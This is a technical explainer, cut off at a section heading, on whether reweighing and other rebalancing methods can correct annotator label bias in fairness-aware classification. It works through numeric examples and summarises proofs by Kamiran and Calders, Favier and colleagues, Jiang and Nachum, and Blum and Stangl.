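# Can rebalancing a dataset correct bias that annotators put into its labels?

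## Biased samples, biased labels and the methods that rebalance data

Supervised machine learning trains a program, called a classifier, on examples that already have answers, or labels. For example, a bank may know which past loan applicants repaid, and a website may have comments that paid workers marked as toxic or harmless. The classifier learns from these examples how to label new cases. If the people who labelled the data were harsher on one group than on another, the classifier tends to learn that too. Researchers have published hundreds of methods against unfair classifiers, and many leave the labels unchanged. They change how much each example counts in training, or how many examples each group contributes. This rebalancing is simple and suits data with too few examples of some group. It is much less clear what it can do when annotators judged some groups differently, because the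 wrong labels remain in the data.

A set of face photographs for training a classifier to recognise happiness may contain many smiling women and few smiling men. Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, call this kind of skewed mixture "data composition bias". Skewed labelling, which they call "annotation bias", can occur even when the set contains as many smiling men as smiling women. For example, the annotators (the people who label the pictures) may label a woman "happy" more readily than a man with the same smile. Adding photographs of smiling men would fix the mixture, but if the same annotators labelled them, it would also add more smiling men labelled "not happy".

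Some notation helps distinguish biased samples from biased labels. Let X be the classifier's input, such as pixels, words or the entries on a form. Y is the true label, 1 for positive and 0 for negative, that an example would have if nobody's group had influenced the judgement. The dataset contains only an observed label, Y′, which may differ from Y. The sensitive attribute A records membership of the groups that may be treated unfairly, such as those defined by sex or race, and Ŷ is the classifier's prediction.

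The base rate of a group is the share of its members with the positive label. Base rates often differ between groups, and a difference alone is little evidence that the labels are biased. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) lists base rates for several popular datasets. In Adult, an income dataset, 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000. This gap presumably reflects a real difference in incomes, though injustice may have contributed to it. In Compas, a set of US criminal records, 61% of white defendants and 48% of African American defendants have no recorded new offence. Part of this gap may come from how offences are recorded. Ceccon and colleagues note that policing concentrates on poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against Black Americans.

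### Where the distortion enters

A dataset reflects reality if its joint distribution P(X, Y) matches the real one. This distribution is the product of P(X), the probability of each example appearing, and P(Y | X), the probability of each label for a given example. Label bias is a systematic difference between observed and true labels that depends on the group, and it distorts P(Y | X). Selection bias distorts which examples enter the dataset but leaves each label correct.

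*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) defines label bias and selection bias formally. Under label bias, an example stays in the dataset with its features unchanged, but its label flips with a probability that depends on the true label and the group. Under selection bias, the label stays correct, but the probability that the example is included depends on the label and the group. This kind of selection also shifts P(Y | X) within the sample, even though no label is wrong. For example, removing half the happy men makes a given male face in the remaining data less likely to be happy. The distinction that selection bias changes P(X) and label bias changes P(Y | X) is therefore only a first approximation. Both can change P(Y | X), but flipped labels change it linearly, while missing examples rescale the odds.

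In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) model three of the forms selection bias can take. A dataset can lose members of a disadvantaged group at random, which shrinks the group but leaves its base rate roughly unchanged. It can lose mostly the group's weaker candidates, for example when women with modest qualifications don't apply for jobs in male-dominated fields but similarly qualified men do. The women in the data then look stronger than women in general. Or somebody can deliberately keep the successes of one group and the failures of the other. Favier and colleagues suspect selection bias in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where the tax administration trained a fraud model on records that relied heavily on tips from citizens. If people report foreigners more readily than compatriots for the same offence, the records overstate foreigners'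 share of fraud even when every recorded case is real.

Counts alone do not show whether the sample or the labels are biased. Suppose a collection has 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group is truly happy. The annotators label 10 of the happy men as unhappy and 10 of the unhappy women as happy, so the observed base rates are 40% for men and 60% for women. The counts would be the same in a different collection of 100 men and 100 women where 40 of the men and 60 of the women really are happy and every label is correct.

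Sample bias and label bias can also cancel each other out. Chen and Joo describe a dataset in which the women are on average less happy than the men, but annotators are quicker to label women happy, so both groups are labelled happy at the same rate and the data look unbiased. To avoid this problem, they define labels as unbiased if men and women with the same facial muscle movements are equally likely to be labelled "happy". Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, also allow for label and selection bias in one dataset, and warn that the two often interact and are then hard to tell apart.

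### Annotator bias, random mistakes and proxy labels

Annotator bias is label bias that arises when annotators judge comparable examples from different groups differently. Shah and colleagues trace it to unrepresentative pools of annotators, lack of expertise and stereotypes. It does not require prejudice. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) study programs that outline regions in an image. Their paper, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, describes annotators who draw boundaries too tight or too loose when the contrast is low, as can happen with certain skin tones in dermatology.

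Ordinary mistakes are a different problem from bias. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write an observed label as the true label plus an error, and split the error into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies, and passing circumstances such as fatigue. A tired annotator may mark "Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is" as false despite knowing that it is true. Combining labels from several annotators largely removes such lapses. If five annotators each err independently on 10% of items, a majority vote errs on fewer than 1%, but voting does not remove a bias that all five share. Chen and Joo observe that makers of crowdsourced image datasets have generally assumed that annotators' individual quirks add up to harmless noise.

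Chew and colleagues use "annotator bias" in a wider sense than bias between groups, and the two are easy to confuse. In their basic equation, an annotator's tendency is a single quantity that applies to every item, so a strict annotator is strict with everybody. For bias between groups, the strictness has to change with whose face or comment the annotator is labelling.

Label bias can also arise when no annotator is at fault, because a dataset records a poor proxy for what it is meant to measure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined an algorithm that predicted health care costs instead of health needs, although unequal access to care means that less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients. The natural remedy is to predict something else, but that doesn't help when the target is right and the judgements are skewed.

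All of this assumes that a true label exists. Chew and colleagues allow that the true label for hate speech or sentiment may differ from one annotator to the next, in which case some disagreement reflects a difference of outlook rather than an error. Chen and Joo can rely on muscle movements, which don't depend on the annotators' opinions. There is no comparable physical evidence for whether a remark is an insult, so its "true label" can mean little more than the judgement of people one has reason to trust on the matter.

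### What counts as rebalancing

*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys 341 publications on making classifiers fairer and sorts them by when their methods intervene. Of these, 123 use methods that change the training data, 212 use methods that change the training procedure and 56 use methods that adjust a model after training. Some use more than one type.

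Rebalancing is one way of changing the training data. It covers any method that weights, resamples, filters or adds examples without changing a label.

- Weighting makes errors on some examples cost more than errors on others. The method called reweighing, from Kamiran and Calders, gives extra weight to combinations of group and label that are rarer than they would be if group and label were independent.
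- Resampling duplicates examples of a small group or drops examples of a large one. It can also imitate weighting, for learning algorithms that do not accept weights.
- Filtering removes examples that meet some criterion, for instance those that most strongly tie a group to a label.
- Adding data means collecting new examples or manufacturing them. SMOTE, a common technique, generates synthetic examples in the neighbourhood of real ones.

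Reweighing uses only the counts of each group and label, so it would assign the same weights to both photograph collections described above, the one with 20 wrong labels and the one with none. This is a reason to doubt that reweighing can correct label bias, but it doesn't prove that it fails, because the classifier's predictions are what matter, and a classifier can be right about a face whose label was wrong.

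Relabelling changes the labels directly. In massaging, a relabelling method also from Kamiran and Calders, a preliminary model ranks the examples, and the method then switches the labels of those near the boundary between positive and negative, typically as many in one direction as in the other. Chen and Joo consider this intrusive and add that it may have legal implications, as a form of training on falsified data. Methods that leave the labels unchanged are attractive because they avoid these objections.

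Other methods leave the dataset unchanged. During training, a regularization term can penalize discrimination, or a constraint can limit it. After training, a method can adjust the predictions, for example by setting a different score threshold for each group. According to *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), most fairness constraints equalize predictions on the implicit assumption that the training data is accurate. In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) group the vast majority of proposed remedies into constraints and the collection of more samples, and find that both typically fail to account for bias in the labels.

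Shah and colleagues recommend stratified sampling or reweighting for selection bias, and post-stratification (a technique from survey research) or retraining the annotators for label bias. This is a sensible default, but the two sets of remedies overlap. Post-stratification is itself a kind of weighting, and Hort and colleagues list work that used reweighing specifically to counter biased labels.

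### Fairness measures and the labels behind them

Demographic parity holds if every group receives positive predictions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to it. A lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, so long as the percentages match. And where true base rates differ, it rules out even a perfect predictor. They proposed equalized odds, which compares people with the same outcome:

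P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires groups to have equal true positive rates (y = 1) and equal false positive rates (y = 0). Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only equal true positive rates. In lending, this means that among people who would repay a loan, the same share of each group should get one.

Both conditions use Y, which Hardt and colleagues take to be the true outcome. Anyone with a biased dataset has only Y′ to use instead. Comparing two classifiers on the 200 photographs with 20 wrong labels shows the effect of this substitution. One classifier reproduces the annotators' labels exactly, and the other is always right about who is happy.

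| Men / women | Copy of the annotators, scored on observed labels | Copy of the annotators, scored on true labels | Perfect classifier, scored on observed labels | Perfect classifier, scored on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted happy | 40% / 60% | 40% / 60% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| True positive rate | 100% / 100% | 80% / 100% | 100% / 83% | 100% / 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% / 0% | 0% / 20% | 17% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
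| Accuracy, both groups together | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |

Measured against the observed labels, the classifier that copies the annotators satisfies equalized odds and equal opportunity exactly, while the perfect classifier appears to disadvantage women. Accuracy also misleadingly favors the copy. Only demographic parity, in the first row, stays the same whichever labels are used, because it depends only on predictions and group membership. Legast and colleagues, using a term from Wachter and co-authors, call equalized odds "bias preserving" when biased labels serve as the ground truth, because a model that replicates those labels perfectly always passes.

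Demographic parity can mislead when labels are suspect. Wrong labels don't affect it, but it also doesn't depend on which people in each group receive the positive predictions. Favier and colleagues illustrate this with the health care case, where equalizing the rates is not enough to undo the bias. The labels of the right patients have to change, or the result may be even further from a fair one.

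They propose a stricter standard, which assumes a fair world that nobody observes directly and a dataset that distorts it. A good correction uses the distorted data to produce a model that is accurate in the fair world. For annotator bias, this means that a model trained on biased labels should come closer to the true labels with the correction than without it. Fairness and accuracy then need not conflict, since accuracy on true labels is partly a measure of fairness, as Legast and colleagues remark.

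The standard is hard to apply because it requires true labels at test time, which real datasets seldom have. Researchers can take data that look fair and corrupt the training labels, so they know exactly how the labels were changed, but the bias is artificial. They can also generate synthetic data or look for a dual-label dataset, which has a biased and a less biased label for each example, so that they can train a model on the biased labels and test it on the less biased ones. Legast and colleagues describe such datasets as very scarce.

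## Reweighing a small dataset with biased labels

The example below uses an invented population because real data can lack true labels. The population has 2,000 people, two groups and two levels of ability, so readers can work out every step of reweighing by hand and compare the results with the true labels.

### The weights and the odds

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each training example a weight that depends only on its group a and its observed label y:

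w(a, y) = P(a) P(y) / P(a, y)

Each weight is the share of the dataset that would have a given combination of group and label if the two were independent, divided by the share that actually has it. Their example is a list of five men and five women who applied for jobs, of whom four men and two women were successful. Under independence, successful women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the list, but they make up only 20%, so each gets a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. Successful men each get 0.75, unsuccessful women 0.67, and the one unsuccessful man 2. After weighting, successful applicants have a total weight of 3 and unsuccessful applicants a total weight of 2 within each sex.

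Kamiran and Calders wanted to address biased labels, among other problems. In one of their scenarios, an employment bureau's records come from past hiring, which favoured white men for board positions. In another, one of several interviewers surveying hospital patients diagnoses anxiety more readily than the rest, so the patients in that interviewer's region look unusually anxious.

The effect of the weights is easiest to follow in odds. If the probability of a positive label is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. Weighting positives by w(a, 1) and negatives by w(a, 0) multiplies the odds of everybody in group a by the same number:

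w(a, 1) / w(a, 0) = (odds of a positive label in the whole dataset) / (odds of a positive label in group a)

A person's other features don't affect the result. This describes an ideal classifier, which takes group membership as an input and fits the weighted data exactly, and real classifiers only approximate it.

### What each kind of bias does to the odds

Favier and colleagues proved how selection bias and label bias each change the probability of a positive label. Only the change from selection bias has the same mathematical form as the reweighing weights.

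Suppose that a person of group a with true label y enters the dataset with probability k(a, y). Among people of that group with the same features, the positives in the dataset are then proportional to p × k(a, 1) and the negatives to (1 − p) × k(a, 0). Dividing one by the other gives

observed odds = true odds × k(a, 1) / k(a, 0)

When selection bias depends only on group and label, it multiplies the odds of a positive label by a constant for each group. Reweighting the examples can undo this by dividing the odds by that constant.

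For label bias, let annotators turn a share r of the group's true positives negative and a share s of its true negatives positive. The observed positives are the true positives that survived plus the negatives that the annotators promoted:

observed probability = (1 − r)p + s(1 − p) = s + (1 − r − s)p

This is a straight line in p, and it does not correspond to any constant factor on the odds. If annotators only turn positives negative (s = 0), restoring the true odds means multiplying the observed odds by

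(1 − (1 − r)p) / ((1 − r)(1 − p))

which grows as p grows. People with a high true probability need a larger correction than people with a low one, and a weight based on group and label can't tell them apart. Favier and colleagues conclude that reweighing rests on the assumption that a specific kind of sampling bias has occurred. Calders is an author of both papers, so this is partly a revision of what he had suggested the method was for. In later experiments Legast and colleagues confirmed that the success of a correction depends on the type of bias.

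### Annotators reject 40% of one group's positives

Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, half of them strong and half weak. In both groups, the correct label is positive for 80% of the strong people and 20% of the weak, so both base rates are 50%. The annotators label everyone in A correctly but mislabel 40% of B's positives as negative, with the same error rate for strong and weak people.

B's observed base rate falls to 30%, and the rate for the whole dataset is 40%. The formula weights A's positives by 0.8 and its negatives by 1.2, and B's positives by 1.33 and its negatives by 0.86. This multiplies the odds of a positive label by 0.67 in A and by 1.56 in B.

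| People | True probability | Observed positives / negatives | Observed probability | Probability after reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strong | 0.80 | 400 / 100 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| A, weak | 0.20 | 100 / 400 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| B, strong | 0.80 | 240 / 260 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| B, weak | 0.20 | 60 / 440 | 0.12 | 0.175 |

In the weighted data, both groups are exactly 40% positive, as intended. But all four probabilities are wrong, including the two for group A, which the annotators had labelled correctly. For strong members of group B, the weights reverse only a third of the drop in probability that the biased labels caused.

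Even the equal rates hold only in the weighted data. Averaged over the actual people, the predicted probability is 43.5% in A and 38.2% in B. The weights change how much strong and weak people count, as well as how much the labels count. In the weighted data, B's 500 strong members count as 543 and A's count as 440.

The probabilities are wrong because the wrong labels are unevenly distributed: 160 of the 260 negatives among B's strong members are wrong, but only 40 of the 440 among its weak members. Reweighing gives all 700 negatives the same weight of 0.86, so it changes the odds of strong and weak members by the same factor. Restoring the true odds would require multiplying the odds of the strong by 4.33 and those of the weak by 1.83. Heinrich Jiang and Ofir Nachum have proved that weights can correct biased labels under a different assumption about how the bias arose.

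### Deleting the same positives instead

Now suppose the labels are all correct, but 40% of B's positives never enter the dataset. B has 800 people left. Its strong members have 240 positives and 100 negatives, and its weak members have 60 positives and 400 negatives. The observed odds are 2.4 and 0.15, each 0.6 times the true odds of 4 and 0.25.

The weights multiply B's odds by 1.33 and A's by 0.8. Both groups end up with odds of 3.2 for the strong and 0.2 for the weak, or probabilities of 0.76 and 0.17, so reweighing has removed the whole difference between the groups. Everyone's odds are still 0.8 times what they should be, because the dataset has 800 positives and 1,000 negatives while the population has equal numbers of each. Anyone who knew the true overall base rate could correct this with one more multiplication.

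In both versions, B loses 200 positives. But when annotators flip a positive label, they also add a false negative, and most of these false negatives are among B's strong members.

### Right decisions from wrong probabilities

Many classifiers only have to accept or reject. With a cutoff of 0.5, a classifier trained on the flipped labels rejects B's strong members because it gives them a probability of 0.48. Reweighing raises that probability to 0.59, so the classifier accepts them, and it still rejects weak members of both groups. Its decisions are then the same as those based on the true probabilities, although every probability it predicts is wrong.

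Whether reweighing helps depends on how many labels the annotators flip. If they flip 70% of B's positives, the observed probability of a positive label for B's strong members is 0.24. Reweighing raises it only to about 0.46, so the classifier still rejects them. In this population, reweighing gets B's strong members accepted when the annotators flip between 37.5% and about 61% of the positives. Below that range, the classifier accepts them without reweighing.

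Reweighing multiplies the odds of everyone in a group by the same constant. This doesn't change their order, so it has the same effect as moving the group's cutoff. When 40% of B's positive labels are flipped, reweighing lowers the cutoff on B's observed probabilities from 0.50 to 0.39. The correct cutoff is 0.30, because somebody in B with a true probability of 0.5 has an observed probability of 0.6 × 0.5. A's cutoff should stay at 0.50, but reweighing raises it to 0.60. Neither error affects the results in this example because nobody is close to the cutoff. If a few people with a true probability of 0.55 joined either group, the classifier would wrongly reject them.

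A better choice of weights would fix all of these decisions. If B's positives counted 2.33 times as much as its negatives, instead of 1.56 times, and A's weights stayed at 1, the cutoffs would be exactly right. B's probabilities would still be wrong, at 0.68 and 0.24. This fits known results on random label errors whose rate depends only on the true label, as in group B. Tewari, Natarajan and colleagues proved in *Learning with Noisy Labels* that training with a suitably weighted loss tolerates such errors. According to *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a study of telescope data, the noisy labels are enough to learn an optimal scoring function, and the only difficulty is finding the threshold. But calculating the 2.33 requires knowing that the annotators flipped 40% of B's positives, and reweighing uses only the counts.

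Separate cutoffs for each group can recover the right decisions only if the bias preserves the ranking within each group, as Favier and Calders (2024) proved in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* They give the example of a hiring model that favours men. The model may score a man higher if he writes his CV in the third person rather than the first, simply because all the "he"s make his sex easier to detect. If this reverses the ranking of two men, no single cutoff for men can correct the order.

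Sometimes the probabilities themselves matter, for example when places are scarce. If 500 places go to the people with the highest scores, A's strong members take all of them both before reweighing, when they score 0.80 against 0.48, and afterwards, when they score 0.73 against 0.59.

### If the true base rates differ

Everything so far, including the deletion example, assumes that the two groups have equal true base rates. Reweighing divides by each group's observed odds, which reveal the selection factor only if the true odds are the same in both groups.

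Suppose instead that all 2,000 labels in the table are correct, and B's strong members have a 0.48 probability of being positive. As with the two photograph collections, the counts are the same, so the weights are too. Reweighing again raises the classifier's estimate for these people to 0.59, and it now wrongly accepts them. Reweighing can also leave real label bias in place. If the true base rates are 30% in A and 50% in B, and annotators mark 40% of B's positives as negative, both observed rates are 30%, so every weight is 1.

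Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured the harm reweighing does when labels are accurate and base rates differ. They simulated a medical condition in 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people. In one setting, the minority made up 20% of the population, and 13.5% of its members had the condition, compared with 10% of the majority. Reweighing raised the share of the minority's cases that a logistic regression missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. The gap between the two groups' miss rates narrowed, but roughly three quarters of the narrowing came from the rise in the minority's rate. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so anyone who checked only accuracy and the gap would have seen an improvement.

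The size of the minority matters because reweighing moves each group's predictions towards the overall rate. For a logistic regression that includes group membership, the shift in log-odds is

logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | group)

where logit is the logarithm of the odds. This is the factor from the beginning of the section, written as a logarithm. A large group dominates the overall rate and so lies close to it, which leaves the small group to move further. When the group with the higher rate was the majority, its share of missed cases rose by only 2 points.

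Ionescu and colleagues add that missing diagnoses can reverse this conclusion. Women from ethnic minorities in the US are less likely to be screened for postpartum depression, so their recorded rate may be too low. In that case, raising their predicted risk may partly correct the error.

### What the observed labels can reveal

The way labels vary with people's features is more informative than the rates. Favier and colleagues worked out what this pattern should look like for each bias under two assumptions about a fair world. The first is that the groups have equal base rates. The second, which they call "We're All Equal", is that people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label whatever their group. Under the second assumption, the groups may still differ in their features, and so in their base rates. The 2,000 people satisfy both assumptions.

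| | Equal base rates | Same features, same chance |
|---|---|---|
| Label bias | The range of true base rates that fits one group must overlap with the range that fits the other | The two groups' observed probabilities lie on a straight line |
| Selection bias | No detectable trace | The two groups' observed odds differ by a constant factor |

*Label bias with equal base rates.* If annotators flip 40% of a group's positives and none of its negatives, nobody in the group can have an observed probability of a positive label above 0.6. An observed probability near 1 is therefore evidence against heavy flipping of this kind, and it narrows the range of possible base rates. In one toy dataset from Favier and colleagues, men with a doctorate always have the positive label and men with only a bachelor's degree never do, which fixes the men's true base rate at 5/7. The women's can be at most 15/37,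 so label bias cannot have produced the gap from equal true rates. The flipped labels in the table are consistent with equal base rates, but the shared rate could be anywhere between 37.5% and 62.5%.

Even with the rate fixed at 50%, the labels are not enough to determine what the annotators did. B would have the same labels if all its strong members and none of its weak members were truly positive, and the annotators had changed 52% of the positives to negative and 12% of the negatives to positive. Favier and colleagues conclude more generally that the data cannot show which cutoffs are right without outside information.

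Under selection bias with equal base rates, a correct model can look unfair. After the deletion, B has 340 strong and 460 weak members. A model that gives them their true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 predicts a positive rate of 45.5% for B and 50% for A. Any method that forces these two rates to be equal on the biased sample moves the predictions away from the true probabilities. Reweighing avoids this because it equalizes the groups' weighted rates of positive labels, not their predicted rates. Label bias doesn't cause the problem because it removes no one from the dataset.

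This test assumes that people with the same features have the same true chance of a positive label in both groups. In the flipped data, B's observed probabilities are then 0.6 times A's for both the strong and the weak. In the data with deletions, B's odds are 0.6 times A's. In principle this difference distinguishes the two biases, but the test for label bias needs at least three kinds of people, because a straight line relating B's probabilities to A's can always be fitted to two.

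The same assumption allows simpler remedies. A classifier that isn't given the group pools A and B, and gives all strong people 0.64 and all weak people 0.16. Even when the annotators flip 70% of B's positives, it gives B's strong members 0.52 and accepts them, while reweighing fails if the classifier is given the group. Training on group A alone recovers 0.8 and 0.2 exactly. Ceccon and colleagues biased real datasets in the same way, by flipping positives of the disadvantaged group, and found that when a fifth of those labels are wrong, it can be better to leave that group's members out of the training data.

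Hiding the group works here because ability is the only other feature. In real data, other features often reveal the group. Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree on census data to predict high incomes. The gap between men and women in the tree's predictions was 16.5 percentage points when the tree used sex and 16.7 when it did not. On Dutch census data, removing sex roughly halved the gap, from 34.9 to 17.9 points.

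All of these tests and remedies also assume that annotators flip labels at the same rate for everyone in a group who has the same true label. In a follow-up paper, Favier and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic. Bias can vary with a feature inside the group, as when someone with a foreign-sounding name faces more rejections than a compatriot with a more common one. If annotators were harsher on B's weak members than on its strong ones, the pattern of errors would differ from the one in the table, but the reweighing formula would give the same weights as long as the total number of flipped labels stayed at 200.

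## Two proofs that biased labels can be overcome without changing them

In the previous example, reweighing led to the right decisions only over a limited range of label errors, and never to the right probabilities. Two papers prove stronger results. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2020) shows that suitable weights can make training on biased labels equivalent to training on the true ones. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows that a fairness constraint, and sometimes a simple reweighting, can lead to the most accurate possible classifier even if annotators have mislabelled most of one group's positives. Each result depends on a different assumption about how annotators err.

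### Biased labels as the nearest unfair labels

Jiang and Nachum imagine somebody who tries to label accurately but has a bias, perhaps unconscious. Let p be the true probability that a person with certain features has a positive label, and q the probability that this labeller gives one. They assume that q is as close as possible to p while still showing a given amount of unfairness, such as a 22-point gap between two groups' base rates.

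They measure closeness by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For one person it is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is zero when q equals p and grows as the two move apart. It is infinite if the labeller ever gives a label whose true probability is zero. Minimizing its average over the population, subject to the given unfairness, leads to a formula for the observed labels:

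observed probability of label y ∝ true probability of label y × exp(−λ c(x, y))

Here c(x, y) expresses the fairness condition for a person with features x, and λ is a number that depends on how unfair the labels are. The sign ∝ means that the two results must still be scaled to add up to 1. With several fairness conditions, the exponent has one such term for each.

For demographic parity, c is zero for negative labels. For positive labels, if the two groups are equally large, it is 1 in the disadvantaged group and −1 in the other. Dividing the formula for positive labels by the one for negative labels then gives

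- observed odds in the disadvantaged group = true odds × exp(−λ)
- observed odds in the other group = true odds × exp(λ)

This labeller multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same constant for everyone in a group, as selection bias does, so weights can undo the bias exactly.

Jiang and Nachum also assume that the true labels satisfy the fairness condition. For demographic parity, that means equal true base rates.

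### Weighting the examples back

If a labeller of this kind doubles the odds in group A and halves them in group B for the 2,000 people from the previous section, the observed base rates are 61% in group A and 39% in group B. Jiang and Nachum weight each example by exp(λ c(x, y)), divided by the sum of that quantity over both possible labels.

| People | True probability | Observed probability | Weight of a positive / negative | Probability after weighting |
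|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strong | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1/3, 2/3 | 0.80 |
| A, weak | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1/3, 2/3 | 0.20 |
| B, strong | 0.80 | 0.67 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0.80 |
| B, weak | 0.20 | 0.11 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0.20 |

The general proof takes one line. Multiplying the observed probability of a label by its weight gives

w(x, y) × observed probability of y = φ(x) × true probability of y

where φ(x) depends on the person's features but not on the label. Weighted training on the observed labels is therefore the same as training on the true labels, except that people with features x count φ(x) times as much. In the table, φ is 0.56 for B's strong members and A's weak ones, and 0.37 for everyone else. The weighted data treat B as 60% strong and A as 40% strong, although half of each group is strong.

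Reweighting does not harm a classifier flexible enough to fit each kind of person separately. A simpler model has to accept more errors on some people to make fewer on others, and the weights change that balance.

Jiang and Nachum also proved that a flexible classifier trained with the right weights on its examples comes arbitrarily close to the true labels, if there is enough data and the label probabilities vary smoothly with the features. The guarantee weakens quickly as features are added. Their bound on the error shrinks as n^(−1/(4 + 2D)) for n examples and D features, so with ten features, halving the bound takes about 17 million times as much data. Their preprint (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) gives a better rate for data that have many features but vary along only a few dimensions.

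### Searching for the weights

The theorem takes λ as known, and in practice nobody knows it. Jiang and Nachum look for it by trial and error:

1. Train a classifier with all examples weighted equally.
2. Measure how far each group's rate of positive predictions lies from the overall rate.
3. Raise the coefficient λ of a group whose rate is too low, and lower that of a group whose rate is too high.
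4. Weight each of the group's positives by e^λ/(1 + e^λ) and each of its negatives by 1/(1 + e^λ).
5. Retrain with the new weights and go back to step 2. Jiang and Nachum used 100 rounds in their experiments.

In the table's example, the search finds the correct weights, because with them the predictions match the true labels and both groups have a rate of 50%. Kamiran and Calders' reweighing would multiply B's odds by only 1.57, based on the observed base rates, but undoing the labeller's halving of those odds requires a factor of 2. So the search improves on reweighing even when both methods use weights of the same form.

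This method cannot correct labels that are biased in another way. If annotators flip 40% of B's positives, as in the previous section, the search stops after multiplying B's odds by about 1.78 and dividing A's by the same number. The average prediction is then 41% in both groups, so demographic parity holds. But A's strong members get a probability of 0.69 and B's get 0.62, when both should get 0.80.

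Equal opportunity and equalized odds cause a further difficulty because they refer to true labels, for which Jiang and Nachum substitute the observed labels. On the 200 photographs described earlier, a classifier that copies the annotators satisfies equal opportunity perfectly on the observed labels, so the search would leave every weight unchanged.

### The digit test and the benchmarks

Jiang and Nachum ran an experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose true labels are known. They changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2", then trained a neural network in several ways and tested it on correct labels.

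| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Changed labels, no correction | 88.18% |
| Changed labels, predictions adjusted afterwards | 89.79% |
| Changed labels, constraint during training | 94.05% |
| Changed labels, Jiang and Nachum's weights | 97.00% |
| True labels | 97.85% |

The weights recovered about nine tenths of the lost accuracy. (In the preprint, accuracy with the weights was 96.16%.) But the test was easier than correcting real annotators' bias in two ways. Jiang and Nachum told the algorithm to predict "2" for 10% of images, which is the rate in the true labels. Someone with only the changed labels would have seen about 28% twos and not known the right target. Also, the twos kept all of their correct labels, and the other digits kept about 80% of theirs. A classifier that learned the most common label for each kind of image would therefore have needed no correction. The uncorrected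 network presumably lost accuracy because it had fitted some of the wrong labels individually.

The test also falls outside the theorem's assumptions. A clearly written 7 has no chance of truly being a 2, and in the KL formula a label with zero true probability also has zero observed probability. The formula therefore can't produce the errors that Jiang and Nachum put into the data. The weights still helped, which is a good sign for the method but doesn't confirm the theory behind it. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't cover biased annotators who label a plainly smiling man "not happy".

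Jiang and Nachum also compared methods on five standard datasets, including Adult and Compas, using four fairness measures on each. Their weights gave the lowest unfairness in 15 of the 20 comparisons. However, they measured both error and unfairness against the observed labels. On a dataset of crime rates in US communities, enforcing demographic parity raised the error from 11.6% to 30.1%. Some of that increase may be a correction if the recorded labels are biased, but all of it is lost accuracy if they are accurate. The benchmarks have no second set of labels that would show which is true.

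### Annotators who flip one group's positives

Blum and Stangl's annotators are closer to those in the previous section. They assume that the data on group A are correct and that three things can happen to group B:

- A true positive stays in the dataset with probability β₊.
- A true negative stays with probability β₋.
- Each positive that stays is mislabelled as negative with probability ν.

Blum and Stangl call the missing examples under-representation bias and the flipped labels labelling bias. The goal is to recover the accept-or-reject decisions of the Bayes optimal classifier, not the exact probabilities. This classifier makes the fewest errors on true labels possible with the available features.

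They make two strong assumptions about the true labels: the optimal classifier accepts the same share of each group, and everyone's true label has the same probability η of disagreeing with that classifier's decision. The 2,000 people satisfy both assumptions. The optimal classifier accepts the strong half of each group, and η is 0.2 because 20% of the strong are truly negative and 20% of the weak are truly positive.

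Unlike Kamiran and Calders' reweighting, Blum and Stangl's leaves A alone and raises the weight of B's positives until B's weighted base rate equals A's. When annotators flip 40% of B's positives, B's observed odds are 0.3/0.7 and A's are 1, so the factor is 2.33. This is the same factor that put the cutoffs exactly right in the previous section. Someone who knows that A's labels are correct and that the true base rates are equal can calculate it from the counts, without knowing the flip rate.

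The factor doesn't have to be exact, because nobody in this population is close to the cutoff. Any factor between 1.08 and 7.33 gives the right decisions. Blum and Stangl proved that, under their assumptions, their factor falls within the corresponding range for any flip rate below 100%.

Their reweighting fails when labels are flipped and examples are missing at the same time. Suppose that 300 of B's 1,200 members are truly positive, and that the features identify them perfectly. Two thirds of the 900 negatives are missing from the dataset, and annotators flip half of the positives. The dataset then has 600 members of B, of whom 150, or 25%, have a positive label. This matches both B's true base rate and A's rate, so the reweighting changes nothing. But half of the 300 people who should be accepted have a negative label, so a classifier would disagree with equally many labels whether it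 accepted or rejected them all. With slightly more flipping, it would reject everyone in B.

### What an equal opportunity constraint can recover

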